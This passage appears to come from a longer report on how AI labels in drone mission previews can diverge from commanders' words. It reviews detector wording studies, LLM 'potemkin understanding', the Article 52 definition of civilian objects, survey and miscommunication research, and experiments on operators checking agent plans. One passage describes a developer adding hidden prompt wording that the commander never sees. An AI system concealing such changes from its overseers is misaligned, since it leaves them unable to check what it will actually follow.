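An open-vocabulary detector has no class list, so researchers have to test what a word covers. In the most careful recent test, *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) kept the pictures, target objects and detector the same and changed only the wording, for example from "bicycle" to "bike", "bicycles" or "a photo of a bicycle". They tested four detectors on 30 kinds of object in each of two collections of ordinary photographs.

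For each kind of object, the gap in average precision between the best and worst wording was measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap ranged from 5.1 to 29.9 points, depending on the detector and the collection. Grounding DINO had average gaps of 23.4 and 29.9 points on the two collections, while OWLv2 stayed close to 5 on both. Common objects were affected too. "Car" and "person" were among the five classes on which Grounding DINO varied most in the first collection, with gaps of at least 37 points.

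A change of wording can remove an object from the screen. In one example, a detector called OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck whether the search word was "person" or "human", but its confidence was 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, the screen shows the person only when the search word is "person".

Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its findings as well as on which objects it finds, so a gap in the score doesn't show how many objects were missed. Thakur and Singhal therefore also report a measure that is closer to extension. It takes the objects a detector found with at least one of two equivalent wordings and gives the share it found with both. For OWLv2 this share was over 99 per cent on both collections. For YOLO-World it was 74 per cent on the collection with less familiar objects. That is not far from the 68 per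 cent overlap in the invented village, even though the two wordings here were supposed to mean the same thing. The measure covers only real examples of the target, so it leaves out anything a detector wrongly added.

The most useful finding is that detectors differ in how sensitive they are to wording. That sensitivity is therefore avoidable in open-vocabulary detection, and a buyer can test for it. But a detector that is consistent across wordings may still disagree with the commander about what counts as a vehicle. It could return exactly the same objects for "vehicle" and "vehicles" and leave out motorcycles both times.

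Thakur and Singhal scored "vehicle" separately when the target was a bicycle, because the word is broader than "bicycle" and a detector that responds to it with a bus has made no mistake. Their results therefore don't show where any detector draws the boundary of "vehicle". To measure that, someone would first have to decide where the boundary should be.

Aerial images are harder for detectors. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors on 3,592 overhead images containing 86,558 marked objects in 80 categories. The best, OWLv2, found only about a quarter of the objects and produced more than two false detections for each true one. All five had learned mainly from ground-level pictures, so their scores are a poor guide to how a detector trained for drones would perform. The changes caused by different wording are more informative.

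Grounding DINO found 218 objects when given the names of all 80 categories at once, and 2,650 when given only the names of the categories in each picture, about three on average. The objects a typed word matches can therefore depend on the other words in the search. Adding synonyms reduced the number from 2,650 to 2,244. Tsourveloudis suggests that some synonyms brought in unwanted meanings, as when "boat", added to "ship", matched small pleasure craft that the collection didn't count.

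He also tried searching for one category at a time, with and without the words "aerial view of" in front. The extra words cut false detections from 2,233 to 160, but true ones also fell, from 3,409 to 2,014. A developer might add such a phrase to make the system more reliable without showing it to the commander, who would still see "vehicle" even though the system would follow fewer vehicles.

In the same paper, Tsourveloudis complains that "vehicle" overlaps with narrower categories in the benchmark, and he lists "passenger car" with "small car" and "pickup truck". The benchmark draws partly on xView, where a "passenger car" is a railway carriage. If the category came from xView, he seems to have mistaken it for a road car.

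### A correct definition is not a correct class

When a language model writes the preview, a commander could ask it to define "vehicle". In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues examined whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then had the models classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts.

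"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines the "potemkin rate" as the share of later questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It reports high rates for every model and in every subject area it covered. In its examples, GPT-4o explains a concept properly and then fails to use it.

Those tasks are quite different from sorting objects in a drone's pictures, and the models are more than a year old, so current ones may make fewer errors of this kind. A person who defines a thing well can usually recognise it too, but the result is still reason to doubt that this holds as strongly for models. A model can give a good definition without being as able to recognise the thing, so the commander should give its definition less weight than a lieutenant's.

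Even a model that applied its definitions perfectly would not settle the matter if a separate detector, built from VisDrone's videos, sorted the objects.

### Civilian structures

Wheels are visible in a camera image, but the law defines "civilian structure" by exclusion. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, civilian objects are all objects that are not military objectives.

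An object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose (meaning intended future use) or current use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When it is doubtful whether a place such as a house, school or place of worship is contributing to military action, the article requires presuming that it is not.

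The article governs attacks, and the drones over the village are only being used for surveillance. But a commander who writes "civilian structures" is using this distinction, and the same label could appear in the preview of an armed mission.

A village school that holds lessons on Monday is a civilian object. If a mortar crew fires from its yard on Tuesday, the school may become a military objective. Once the crew has left for good on Wednesday, it is a civilian object again. Its roof looks the same on all three days. Software that labels the school "civilian structure" on a screen must get that label from a source, most obviously the building's appearance, a map layer or a no-strike list.

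A camera can establish an object's location, but it is most useful for identifying the object's nature, since things like bunkers are often recognizable by sight. It can record use only if the use is visible during filming, and it can't record what someone intends to do with a building later. None of the classes under "building" in xView separates civilian from military. An aircraft hangar, for example, could belong to a flying club or an air force. A classifier trained to separate the two would probably learn what civilian buildings usually look like, and would then get Tuesday's school wrong. It could also make the more dangerous mistake of classifying a row of identical tents as an army camp when families were living in them.

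Software that takes building outlines from a stored map layer doesn't have to recognise buildings itself, but every map has its own definition of a building. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) describes the rules of BDOT10k, a Polish topographic database. Its "building" class includes structures larger than 40 square metres and some smaller non-residential ones, but excludes temporary, small and garden structures. Its maintainers update it progressively, every three to five years. A tent where a family lives would be left out even just after an update. To score a building detector against the database, the researchers had to add greenhouses, parking shelters and other structures missing from its building class, and set aside areas where buildings had changed.

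Other maps use different rules for what counts as a building. *An unsupervised, open-source workflow for 2D and 3D building mapping* (2022) compares official data for Denver and New York City and finds the building counts so different that the cities may not define buildings the same way. *The P3 Dataset* (2025) shows a garage that annotators did not label as a building, although similar structures in another image tile are labeled as buildings.

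Coverage varies even more. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) lists 0.45 billion buildings in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and 1.4 billion in Microsoft's collection, which leaves out China. The atlas itself has 2.75 billion, including outlines generated for it because none of its sources was complete. These collections cover different regions and years, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Still, when a preview reads "avoid civilian structures", the number of houses protected could differ greatly depending on which collection the developer loaded.

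Even a perfect map of buildings would not explain the word "civilian". Some maps record a function, such as "school", but this is the building's normal function on the day of the survey. For the village school, that label would be correct on Monday and Wednesday only by luck, and it would not show how the building was used on Tuesday.

Armed forces keep no-strike lists of places they must not attack, such as hospitals and religious sites. People with access to intelligence compile these lists, so an entry can reflect facts about a place's use that no camera would reveal. But the lists leave out houses that nobody has considered, which are civilian objects under Article 52. If software treats a no-strike list as its class of civilian structures, it reverses the legal default, and most of the village falls outside the class. Entries also go out of date when a clinic moves or fighters occupy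 a listed building.

For the village order, the software can avoid having to distinguish civilian structures from others by treating every structure as civilian. The drones only have to keep their distance, so this would make a few routes longer, and it is consistent with the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The label "structures" would then be more accurate than "civilian structures". The software could still miss the tent, but better detectors and more recent maps can make that less likely.

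That shortcut fails when a mission depends on telling civilian buildings from military ones. Someone then has to judge what each building contributes to military action and what attacking it would achieve that day, which no one can determine from a roof, map or list.

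## Studies of people who use the same word for different things

The gaps between machine classes and ordinary words would do little harm if commanders noticed them. A commander unsure whether "vehicle" included motorcycles could ask an engineer or query the software. But psychologists have often observed two people using the same words to mean different things, and many of those people carried on without noticing.

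### How much agreement people expect

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or one US politician. Someone assigned "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair came up twice so the researchers could check whether people gave the same answer. On every question, people also guessed how many others out of 100 would agree with them.

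People gave the same answer the second time in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not choosing at random. The paper reports that average agreement between people was 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent for different words, and concludes that two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. That conclusion is doubtful because even when a group splits evenly between two answers, about half of all pairs agree, and any other split produces more agreement. Simple agreement could not have averaged 33 per cent for any word, so these figures are probably on some other scale, and people may have agreed more often than the paper suggests.

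The finding about expected agreement is better supported. People expected roughly two thirds of others to agree with them, whether actual agreement was near zero or as high as about 80 per cent. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. Some of the rarest answers must have been slips, because people contradicted themselves on about one question in eight. Someone who clicked on the wrong animal would still expect others to agree with the answer they meant to give. But slips can't explain why people in a sizeable minority also expected two thirds of others to agree.

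In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

Neither experiment measured extension, the set of things a person applies a word to. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still pick out the same penguins at the zoo. Marti and colleagues cite 1973 work by the linguist William Labov as evidence on boundaries. Labov found that people put the line between cups and bowls in different places as height and width changed, and that they disagreed more about odd shapes than about typical ones. Commanders may similarly disagree about whether a label covers a tractor or a wreck, while each assumes that most people would draw the line where they do.

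### Survey words with official definitions

Government surveys are a closer parallel to a machine class, because each everyday word in them has an official definition that respondents never see. One US survey asks whether a household has bought "household furniture". The definition includes beds, bookcases and footstools, and excludes lamps, televisions and garden furniture. Someone who has bought only a lamp and answers "yes" may be using the word correctly in its everyday sense, but the answer is wrong by the survey's definition.

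Survey organisations often train interviewers not to explain words that people may understand differently, so that every respondent hears the same question. If a respondent asks what a word means, a strict interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you".

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, measured how much this practice reduces accuracy. They had 55 Census Bureau interviewers telephone 109 people in a laboratory and ask them 12 questions from government surveys. The respondents answered about fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and job descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answer under the official definition. Half of the scenarios were straightforward and half were boundary cases. In one straightforward scenario, Pat babysat for one family and clearly had one job. In the boundary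 case, she babysat for several families, which the official definition also counts as one job.

Respondents got nearly all the straightforward scenarios right, whatever the interviewer did. On the boundary cases, they were right only 27 per cent of the time when the interviewer explained nothing. Accuracy rose to 87 per cent when interviewers explained the terms in their own words whenever they thought it necessary.

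Other interviewers could explain a term only when the respondent asked, and accuracy in those groups fell in between. The paper reports a gain of about seven points for each extra minute of interview, which would put their accuracy between 55 and 60 per cent.

The respondents who had to ask did worse because they didn't ask often enough. Across all the groups in which an explanation was available, respondents asked for one in 47 per cent of boundary cases and 16 per cent of straightforward ones. They had some sense of when a word might not fit, but they didn't ask in more than half of the boundary cases. When interviewers gave no explanations, respondents asked for one on fewer than 2 per cent of questions.

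The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had deliberately made half of them awkward. Conrad and Schober (2000) had already tested the same idea on real households in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*. Interviewers telephoned 227 people around the United States twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about their homes and purchases. The first interview was always strict. In the second, about half the respondents had another strict interviewer and the rest had one who could explain the questions.

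In the first interview, 57 per cent of the purchases people listed fitted the official definitions. The figure was still 57 per cent when the second interview was also strict, but it was 95 per cent when the second interviewer could explain the definitions. One respondent told the first interviewer that five people lived in the home, counting a sister who was at college. The second interviewer mentioned that people living away at college don't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

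The second group of interviewers were told to encourage questions about any word that raised the slightest doubt. In the interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents asked about a word on only 6 of 165 questions (4 per cent). They gave a different answer from the week before on 35 of the 165, and in all 35 cases the interviewer had stepped in to clarify something.

The 4 per cent figure slightly understates how readily respondents asked, because on 73 of the questions the interviewer gave part of the definition straight after reading the question, before the respondent had much chance to ask. But even if all six requests came from the other 92 questions, respondents asked on fewer than 7 per cent of them.

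Better wording would have prevented some of these misunderstandings. Most misunderstandings of "moving" came from people who counted their own travel or the hire of a van, when the survey meant only professional movers, and Conrad and Schober suggest that adding "professional" would have helped. "Household furniture" was harder to fix, because people went wrong on 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. A designer of plan previews could face either situation. If a system's "vehicle" class mainly leaves out motorcycles, "cars, trucks and buses" is a short and accurate replacement, but no short label would be accurate for a class with dozens of exceptions.

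### Confidence in understanding

Respondents who stay silent may have no doubts or may keep their doubts to themselves. Some experiments have asked people directly how well they think they understood others or were understood.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud and try to convey one meaning of each. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", either Angela or the man could have had the gun. Other sentences contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses". The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that most participants were undergraduates and that speakers turned round after each sentence so that they couldn't judge their success from the listener's face.

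In the experiment with 40 pairs, listeners misunderstood 39 per cent of the sentences. They were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, according to the university's own account, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*.

That account also claims that when speakers thought they had succeeded, the listener had misunderstood 46 per cent of the time. This doesn't fit the other figures. If nearly half of the sentences that speakers trusted had failed, and most of those they distrusted had failed too, listeners would have misunderstood well over 39 per cent. The numbers do add up if speakers thought they had got through on 46 per cent of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and on 88 per cent of those that listeners understood:

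0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.72

Speakers believed that listeners had understood 72 per cent of the sentences, but listeners had understood 61 per cent. The speakers were moderately overconfident, and they suspected slightly more than half of the failures to understand.

Speakers overestimated themselves less on ambiguous words than on ambiguous sentence structures. Henly attributed this to speakers realising that tone of voice can't show which kind of "letter" they mean. This suggests that people can allow for an ambiguous word, which is mildly encouraging for labels, but the researchers had told these speakers in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

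Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. By analogy, a staff officer who knows what the commander meant might judge a preview more accurately than the commander who wrote the order.

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau and colleagues tried to make successful communication very unlikely. They sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One person in each pair said phrases such as "What have you been up to?" while trying to convey one of four meanings, which ranged from friendly interest to a hint that the other person had been unfaithful. Listeners chose the right meaning 44 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but thought they had chosen correctly 85 per cent of the time. When 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard recordings of the phrases, they were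 right 35 per cent of the time and thought they were right 65 per cent of the time.

The Americans had more help than this suggests, because they had the phrases and the four possible meanings in English. In *Illusions of understanding*, an online discussion of the study, Bob Ladd pointed out that listeners could rely only on tone of voice, speed and similar cues. The task tested how well people read a stranger's tone, which is quite different from testing whether they know what a word covers.

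The method also exaggerates the gap. Listeners could only answer yes or no when asked whether they had chosen correctly, so someone who was 60 per cent sure of every answer could reasonably say yes all 12 times and appear to claim a perfect score. But people who say yes only when they are more likely right than wrong should be right more than half the times they say it. The Chinese listeners were right 46 per cent of the times they said yes and the Americans 38 per cent, so at least some of the overconfidence was real.

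Among the Chinese pairs, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded on 61 per cent of phrases, and in almost half of those cases they were both wrong. Neither would then have had a reason to check with the other, even if the experiment had allowed it. A commander who approves a preview with a hidden mismatch is in much the same position, because the software has detected no mismatch to report.

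Lau and colleagues accept that their results apply less clearly to ordinary conversation, where people can reply, which ought to help. But they give an example in which replying didn't help enough. A travel agent asked a customer named Bassok for a first initial. The customer said "Y", and the agent explained that she needed it for the reservation. The customer realised that the agent had heard "why", said that Y was the initial, and spelled out the surname. The agent apparently took the last two letters, O and K, to mean "OK". She said OK and sent a ticket for Y. Bass.

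Another study examined hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important. This happened even though the interns could talk to each other and the stakes were high, and they still rated the handovers as good.

### Whether familiarity adds to the confidence

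If familiar words produce false confidence, people should overestimate their understanding more when speech resembles their own. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) came closest to testing this. The researchers played 12 sentences, each with four possible meanings, to 116 Italians who had learned neither Spanish nor Chinese. Some heard Spanish, and others heard a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu. A second study used the same recordings with 296 Mandarin speakers, whose language is closer to the dialect than to Spanish. The researchers also tested native Spanish speakers on the Spanish recordings.

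| Listeners | Language they heard | Meanings they got right | Meanings they thought they got right | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian speakers | Spanish (close) | 39.8% | 80.1% | 40.3 points |
| Italian speakers | Jiangsu dialect (distant) | 26.2% | 54.5% | 28.2 points |
| Mandarin speakers | Jiangsu dialect (close) | 29.8% | 82.8% | 53.0 points |
| Mandarin speakers | Spanish (distant) | 32.2% | 77.2% | 45.0 points |
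| Spanish speakers | Spanish (native) | 41.6% | 89.5% | 47.8 points |

All the foreign listeners saw a translation of each sentence before they heard it, so the closer language could help them only by making the speaker's tone easier to read. It seems to have helped the Italians, who did better with Spanish. The Mandarin speakers did no better with the dialect than with Spanish, but they believed they had. Their result is more useful here because it shows greater confidence without better understanding.

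Closeness had a modest effect of 12 points in the first study and 8 in the second. People also greatly overestimated their understanding in the distant language, so familiarity added to an existing illusion. Ren and colleagues report that confidence statistically accounted for the effect, but this finding adds little, since being confident in an answer is almost the same as believing it correct.

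Talking to someone familiar may have a similar effect. Ren and colleagues cite work by Savitsky and others, who found that speakers overestimated how well listeners understood them, and did so more with their spouses than with strangers.

These experiments show that familiar speech can make people surer of what someone means without making them more accurate, though none of them concerned the boundaries of a category. A preview that shows the commander's own word would probably have a similar effect, because that word is very familiar to the commander, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

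### Crossed conversations

People might still notice a misunderstanding once it affected what the other person said. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes, looking for colour differences between their copies of a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected each student to someone from another pair, who was discussing a cartoon of different people. When the researchers described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, all said the person in it would notice.

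Afterwards the students had to say whether some of their messages had come from a stranger, and they won $3 if they were right. Of the 19 students whose answers were consistent, 8 (42 per cent) had not noticed. In a second study, new students discussed which of the famous people they would most like to spend a day with, and 5 of 15 missed the crossings. When the researchers kept only the conversations in which the crossings had left obvious traces, 3 of 11 students (27 per cent) in the second study still missed them.

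These samples are very small. The students had an even chance of guessing right, and 6 of 20 students in chats without crossings thought there had been some. A few of those who "noticed" were probably guessing, so the share who missed the crossings may be higher. But the share may be lower among commanders about to launch drones, who have more reason to pay attention than students chatting about celebrities.

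Four outside judges later read the transcripts and misclassified one of the 20 crossed ones from the first study and four of the 20 from the second. The transcripts contained evidence of the crossings, and the judges knew to look for it. A preview with a hidden mismatch may contain no such evidence.

### Four battalions and their situation reports

The experiments described so far used students, paid volunteers and people reached by phone. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, studied professionals who had two weeks to understand one another. They had also given backbriefs, which plan previews resemble.

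Four active-duty battalions took part: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Each received a brigade's order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commanders and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of the commander's intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

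The two situation reports that followed were fictional updates describing situations that the companies' briefed plan did not cover. In the first, something blocked the companies from completing their task, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the second, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough to work out an answer.

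The battalion commanders said how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders, who did not know the study was about intent, said what they would do. The battalion commanders then compared the two sets of answers.

Sixteen company commanders each received two reports, making 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 per cent. Shattuck thought this was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by luck. In another three, the battalion commander accepted a response that differed substantially from what was expected, because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, 11 matches remain, or 34 per cent.

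The last three could be counted either way. A statement of intent is supposed to leave room for more than one solution, so a commander who is content with a different one may have got what he wanted. If they count as matches, the total is 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. But the battalion commanders may also have accepted these answers too readily because they sounded familiar, as a commander may do with a plan preview.

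Company commanders who had worked longer for their battalion commanders did not seem to do better. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months, but 16 officers are too few to rule out an effect.

Not all the failures came from differences over words. Some company commanders had gaps in their tactical knowledge, and one wanted to move his unit when there was no time. Others waited for more information, or stuck to their assigned task after events had made it pointless. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Sometimes, though, battalion and company commanders disagreed about doctrinal terms. Shattuck's example is "delay", which in American doctrine means giving up ground to gain time while wearing the enemy down. He does not report how many failures came from such disagreements, so the 34 per cent doesn't measure how common they are.

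The study had no comparison group that skipped the backbriefs, and the backbriefs may well have prevented other failures. It also did not test how often battalion commanders would have matched their own answers a week later, which would surely have been less than 100 per cent of the time.

Even so, two short situation reports exposed differences between the officers that two weeks of planning and a round of backbriefs had not removed. A backbrief describes what a subordinate will do if events go as expected. In that case, two officers with different ideas of "delay" may make the same moves, so the plan looks right to both. The reports changed the circumstances enough that the officers' ideas of "delay" led them to act differently.

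Shattuck recommended that units use the method for training. The executive officer writes three to five reports, and the commander and each subordinate are filmed separately as they reason aloud about them. They then watch the recordings together and look for differences in reasoning, even where they chose the same action. The method does not require the subordinate to be human. Shattuck also warned that officers may misunderstand each other when they disagree about a doctrinal term without knowing it.

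An eyewitness account in Armchair General, a military history magazine, describes such a misunderstanding during an exercise at the US Army's National Training Center. A brigade commander ordered light infantry to clear a pass without saying whether he meant clearing the route of obstacles or clearing the pass of enemy troops. A unit that had not deployed for a fight ran into one, and the brigade lost its objective for the day. This is one person's recollection, and it can't show how often such misunderstandings happen. But this one happened even though the word came from a 30-page written order between officers of the same army, who might have been expected to share a vocabulary.

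### Why people do not ask

People ask about a word when something puzzles them, and a familiar word is not puzzling in itself. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the survey experiments. "Job" and "furniture" were equally familiar in the straightforward and awkward scenarios, but respondents asked what the words meant roughly three times as often in the awkward ones, such as when they had a receipt for a lamp and had to decide whether a lamp was furniture.

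A commander reading a preview usually has less information than a survey respondent, because the vehicles in question may not have appeared yet. If respondents ask for clarification in fewer than half of the cases where they have an awkward example in front of them, a commander without one will probably ask even less often.

People who suspect a misunderstanding may also keep quiet out of embarrassment. Galantucci and Roberts note that people often avoid correcting misunderstandings because doing so can have unwelcome social consequences. A captain may not want to ask a colonel what "delay" means, and someone on the phone to a government interviewer may just want the call to end.

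Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because people were also overconfident when they could have admitted doubt without embarrassment. The participants in Marti and colleagues' study expected too much agreement even when typing their estimates into a web page, and the listeners in Ren and colleagues' experiments claimed too much understanding when rating their own answers to recordings.

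If embarrassment were the main problem, commanders should ask a machine more freely than they would ask a colonel. If they instead have no doubts, they would mostly ignore an "ask me anything" button beside the preview, much as the survey respondents made little use of their invitation to ask.

### When the partner is a machine

The participants in these studies were all dealing with other people or recordings of them, and a commander may be warier of software. The Mandarin speakers in Lau and colleagues' experiment expected the Americans to understand less than Chinese listeners would, which is some evidence that people adjust to a partner who seems unlikely to understand them. But they did not adjust enough, since they expected the Americans to get 50 per cent of the meanings right and the true figure was 35 per cent.

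People also change their words for a computer. In experiments that Holly Branigan and colleagues published in 2011, people took turns naming pictures with a partner they believed was either a person or a computer. The partner's answers were scripted in both cases. People were more likely to repeat the partner's word for an object if they thought the partner was a computer, especially a less capable one. They seem to have assumed that a limited partner needed familiar words.

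This shows that people think about what a machine can understand, which is a reason to hope that commanders would question its labels. But the same habit could also lead operators to adopt the machine's labels without finding out what they cover. An operator who finds that the software responds to "vehicle" and not to "pickup" will learn to say "vehicle", and the order and the preview will then match.

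Software also lacks the survey interviewers' ability to hear a long pause or an uncertain answer and offer an explanation, but the interviewers usually did not need such cues. In the transcribed interviews from the household survey, they clarified 143 questions, and on 137 of them the respondent had not asked for help and had usually shown no sign of trouble. The interviewers had studied the definitions and could guess where people would misunderstand. Software could do something similar if its developers recorded where a class's meaning differs from ordinary usage, and the published class lists suggest that developers often know where it does.

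Schober and colleagues expected their findings to extend to user interfaces but did not show that they do. They mention earlier work on questionnaires that people completed on a computer, in which greater accuracy again took more time. Conrad and Schober warn, based on preliminary results, that respondents who received a complete definition with every question may have found it irritating, and commanders waiting to start a mission would probably be no more patient.

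The human studies are least informative about the effects of practice. An operator may use the same system for months, while most of these participants spent less than an hour on the task. Shattuck's officers and Savitsky's married couples suggest that time together is not enough to prevent misunderstandings, but neither study gave people regular feedback on what they had misunderstood. An operator who watches a drone ignore a motorcycle learns immediately that the system's class "vehicle" may not include motorcycles. If the motorcycle leaves while no drone is watching, the operator learns nothing and the mission appears to have succeeded.

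## Experiments with operators who check plans and machine explanations

Unlike the survey respondents and the students in the chat experiments, an operator who checks a machine's plan has a particular reason to expect a misunderstanding, because the operator's job is to find what is wrong with the plan. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people do this job, often with simulated uncrewed vehicles.

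An operator can miss a hidden mismatch for at least three reasons. The screen may contain no visible cue, as when the preview shows only the words "Follow vehicles leaving village". The operator may have too little time to find a cue, such as the lack of a map symbol for the tractor by the well, while five other drones need attention. Or the operator may have time to find the cue but trust the plan too much to look, because the last forty plans were fine. An extra minute could help an overloaded operator but not one whose screen has no cue.

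Most of the experiments are about time and trust. To score an operator's decision, researchers need a right answer that a careful person could have reached, so they usually put a cue to that answer on the screen or in the operator's briefing.

### Three levels of transparency

Agent transparency is the display of a system's plan, reasons, expected results and uncertainty to its operator. Many experiments vary it according to a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 in a US Army Research Laboratory report, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. It adapts an older theory of how people keep track of a situation, by perceiving its elements, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, sets out the model's three levels:

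- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs behind the proposal.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

Chen and colleagues did not think every display needed all three. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result.

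Suppose the software for the village order has a vehicle class without motorcycles, and its preview shows all three levels. Level 1 might read "Follow vehicles leaving village. Drone 2 takes the north road, drone 4 the south road." Level 2 might add that drone 2 is the fastest, and that every vehicle seen that day used one of the two roads. Level 3 might give a 93 per cent chance of following every vehicle, or less if cloud comes in. All of this can be true of the software's vehicle class but false of the commander's, which includes motorcycles. The 93 per cent is the chance of following every car, truck and bus, and the warning about cloud doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the software has no uncertainty about motorcycles to report.

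One line in this invented preview could still reveal the mismatch. A commander who knows that motorcycles use the footpath may wonder why the preview puts every vehicle on the roads. Reasons can show what a machine's class includes when they mention something that depends on the class. Reasons that mention only speed, fuel and weather add detail to the plan without making the class any clearer.

Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) write in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, an Army report that Chen co-authored, that the model lets operators compare the agent's picture of the world with their own. They also warn that people and agents represent the world differently, and that each must be able to interpret the other's symbols. The three levels do not guarantee this. An operator can compare the two pictures only if the display shows them in enough detail to reveal their differences,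 and the label "vehicles" may be too general.

### How often operators reject a bad plan

In the usual experiment, a volunteer supervises several simulated vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as the alternative. The recommendation is sometimes wrong, and the volunteer decides whether to follow it. Researchers vary how much of the agent's reasoning appears on the screen and measure how often volunteers accept good recommendations and how often they reject bad ones (the correct rejection rate).

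Mercado and colleagues report an influential version of this experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Each volunteer completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a sprocket-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty, using see-through wedges and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

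*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) reports a larger experiment from Shayne Loft's research group in Australia. In it, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They weighed each vehicle's travel time, fuel consumption and risk of discovery, along with conditions such as rain on its path. The software's advice was wrong on a quarter of the missions. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed graphs of how the software calculated each score and which conditions it took into account.

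The table gives the results. Bhaskara reports the gains over Mercado's basic display, and subtracting them gives the approximate rates in the first row.

| Experiment | What the display showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
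| Tatasciore and colleagues | Weights of the factors | 86% | 72% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Weights, calculations and predicted effects | 91% | 73% |

With Mercado's basic display, volunteers were right on about 68 per cent of the missions, only slightly better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. With the fullest display they were right on about 86 per cent. The notes on uncertainty raised the rejection of bad plans by 14 points without lowering the acceptance of good ones, so people had become better at telling them apart, not just more suspicious. Response time and workload did not increase. The main weakness is that each person saw only three bad plans per display, so their rejection rate for each display could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

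The students in Loft's laboratory saw 25 bad plans with each display. The fuller display did not help them reject these plans, as the difference between rejection rates of 72 and 73 per cent is well within chance. With the fuller display, they rejected about four fewer good plans in every hundred missions. They also decided about a second faster, rated their workload slightly lower (4.2 instead of 4.5 on a ten-point scale) and trusted the software more.

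In practice missions without advice, these students picked the better vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. When the advice was wrong, they picked it only 72 or 73 per cent of the time, so the advice may have misled some of them. The comparison is rough, because the practice came first and the missions with bad advice may have been harder.

Results from other experiments also conflict. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), volunteers defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency in this experiment made people's use of advice more accurate without increasing decision time or workload. But the same paper reports that Bhaskara and others found the opposite in 2021, when people given more transparency rejected fewer bad recommendations and became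 worse at telling good advice from bad.

The content of the extra information may explain part of this. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, an agent advised a convoy to change its route. Operators followed bad advice less often when the display added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The improvement disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report behind that reason. Wright and colleagues thought the time had made the advice ambiguous, since operators had to decide for themselves how much to rely on an hour-old report of fog.

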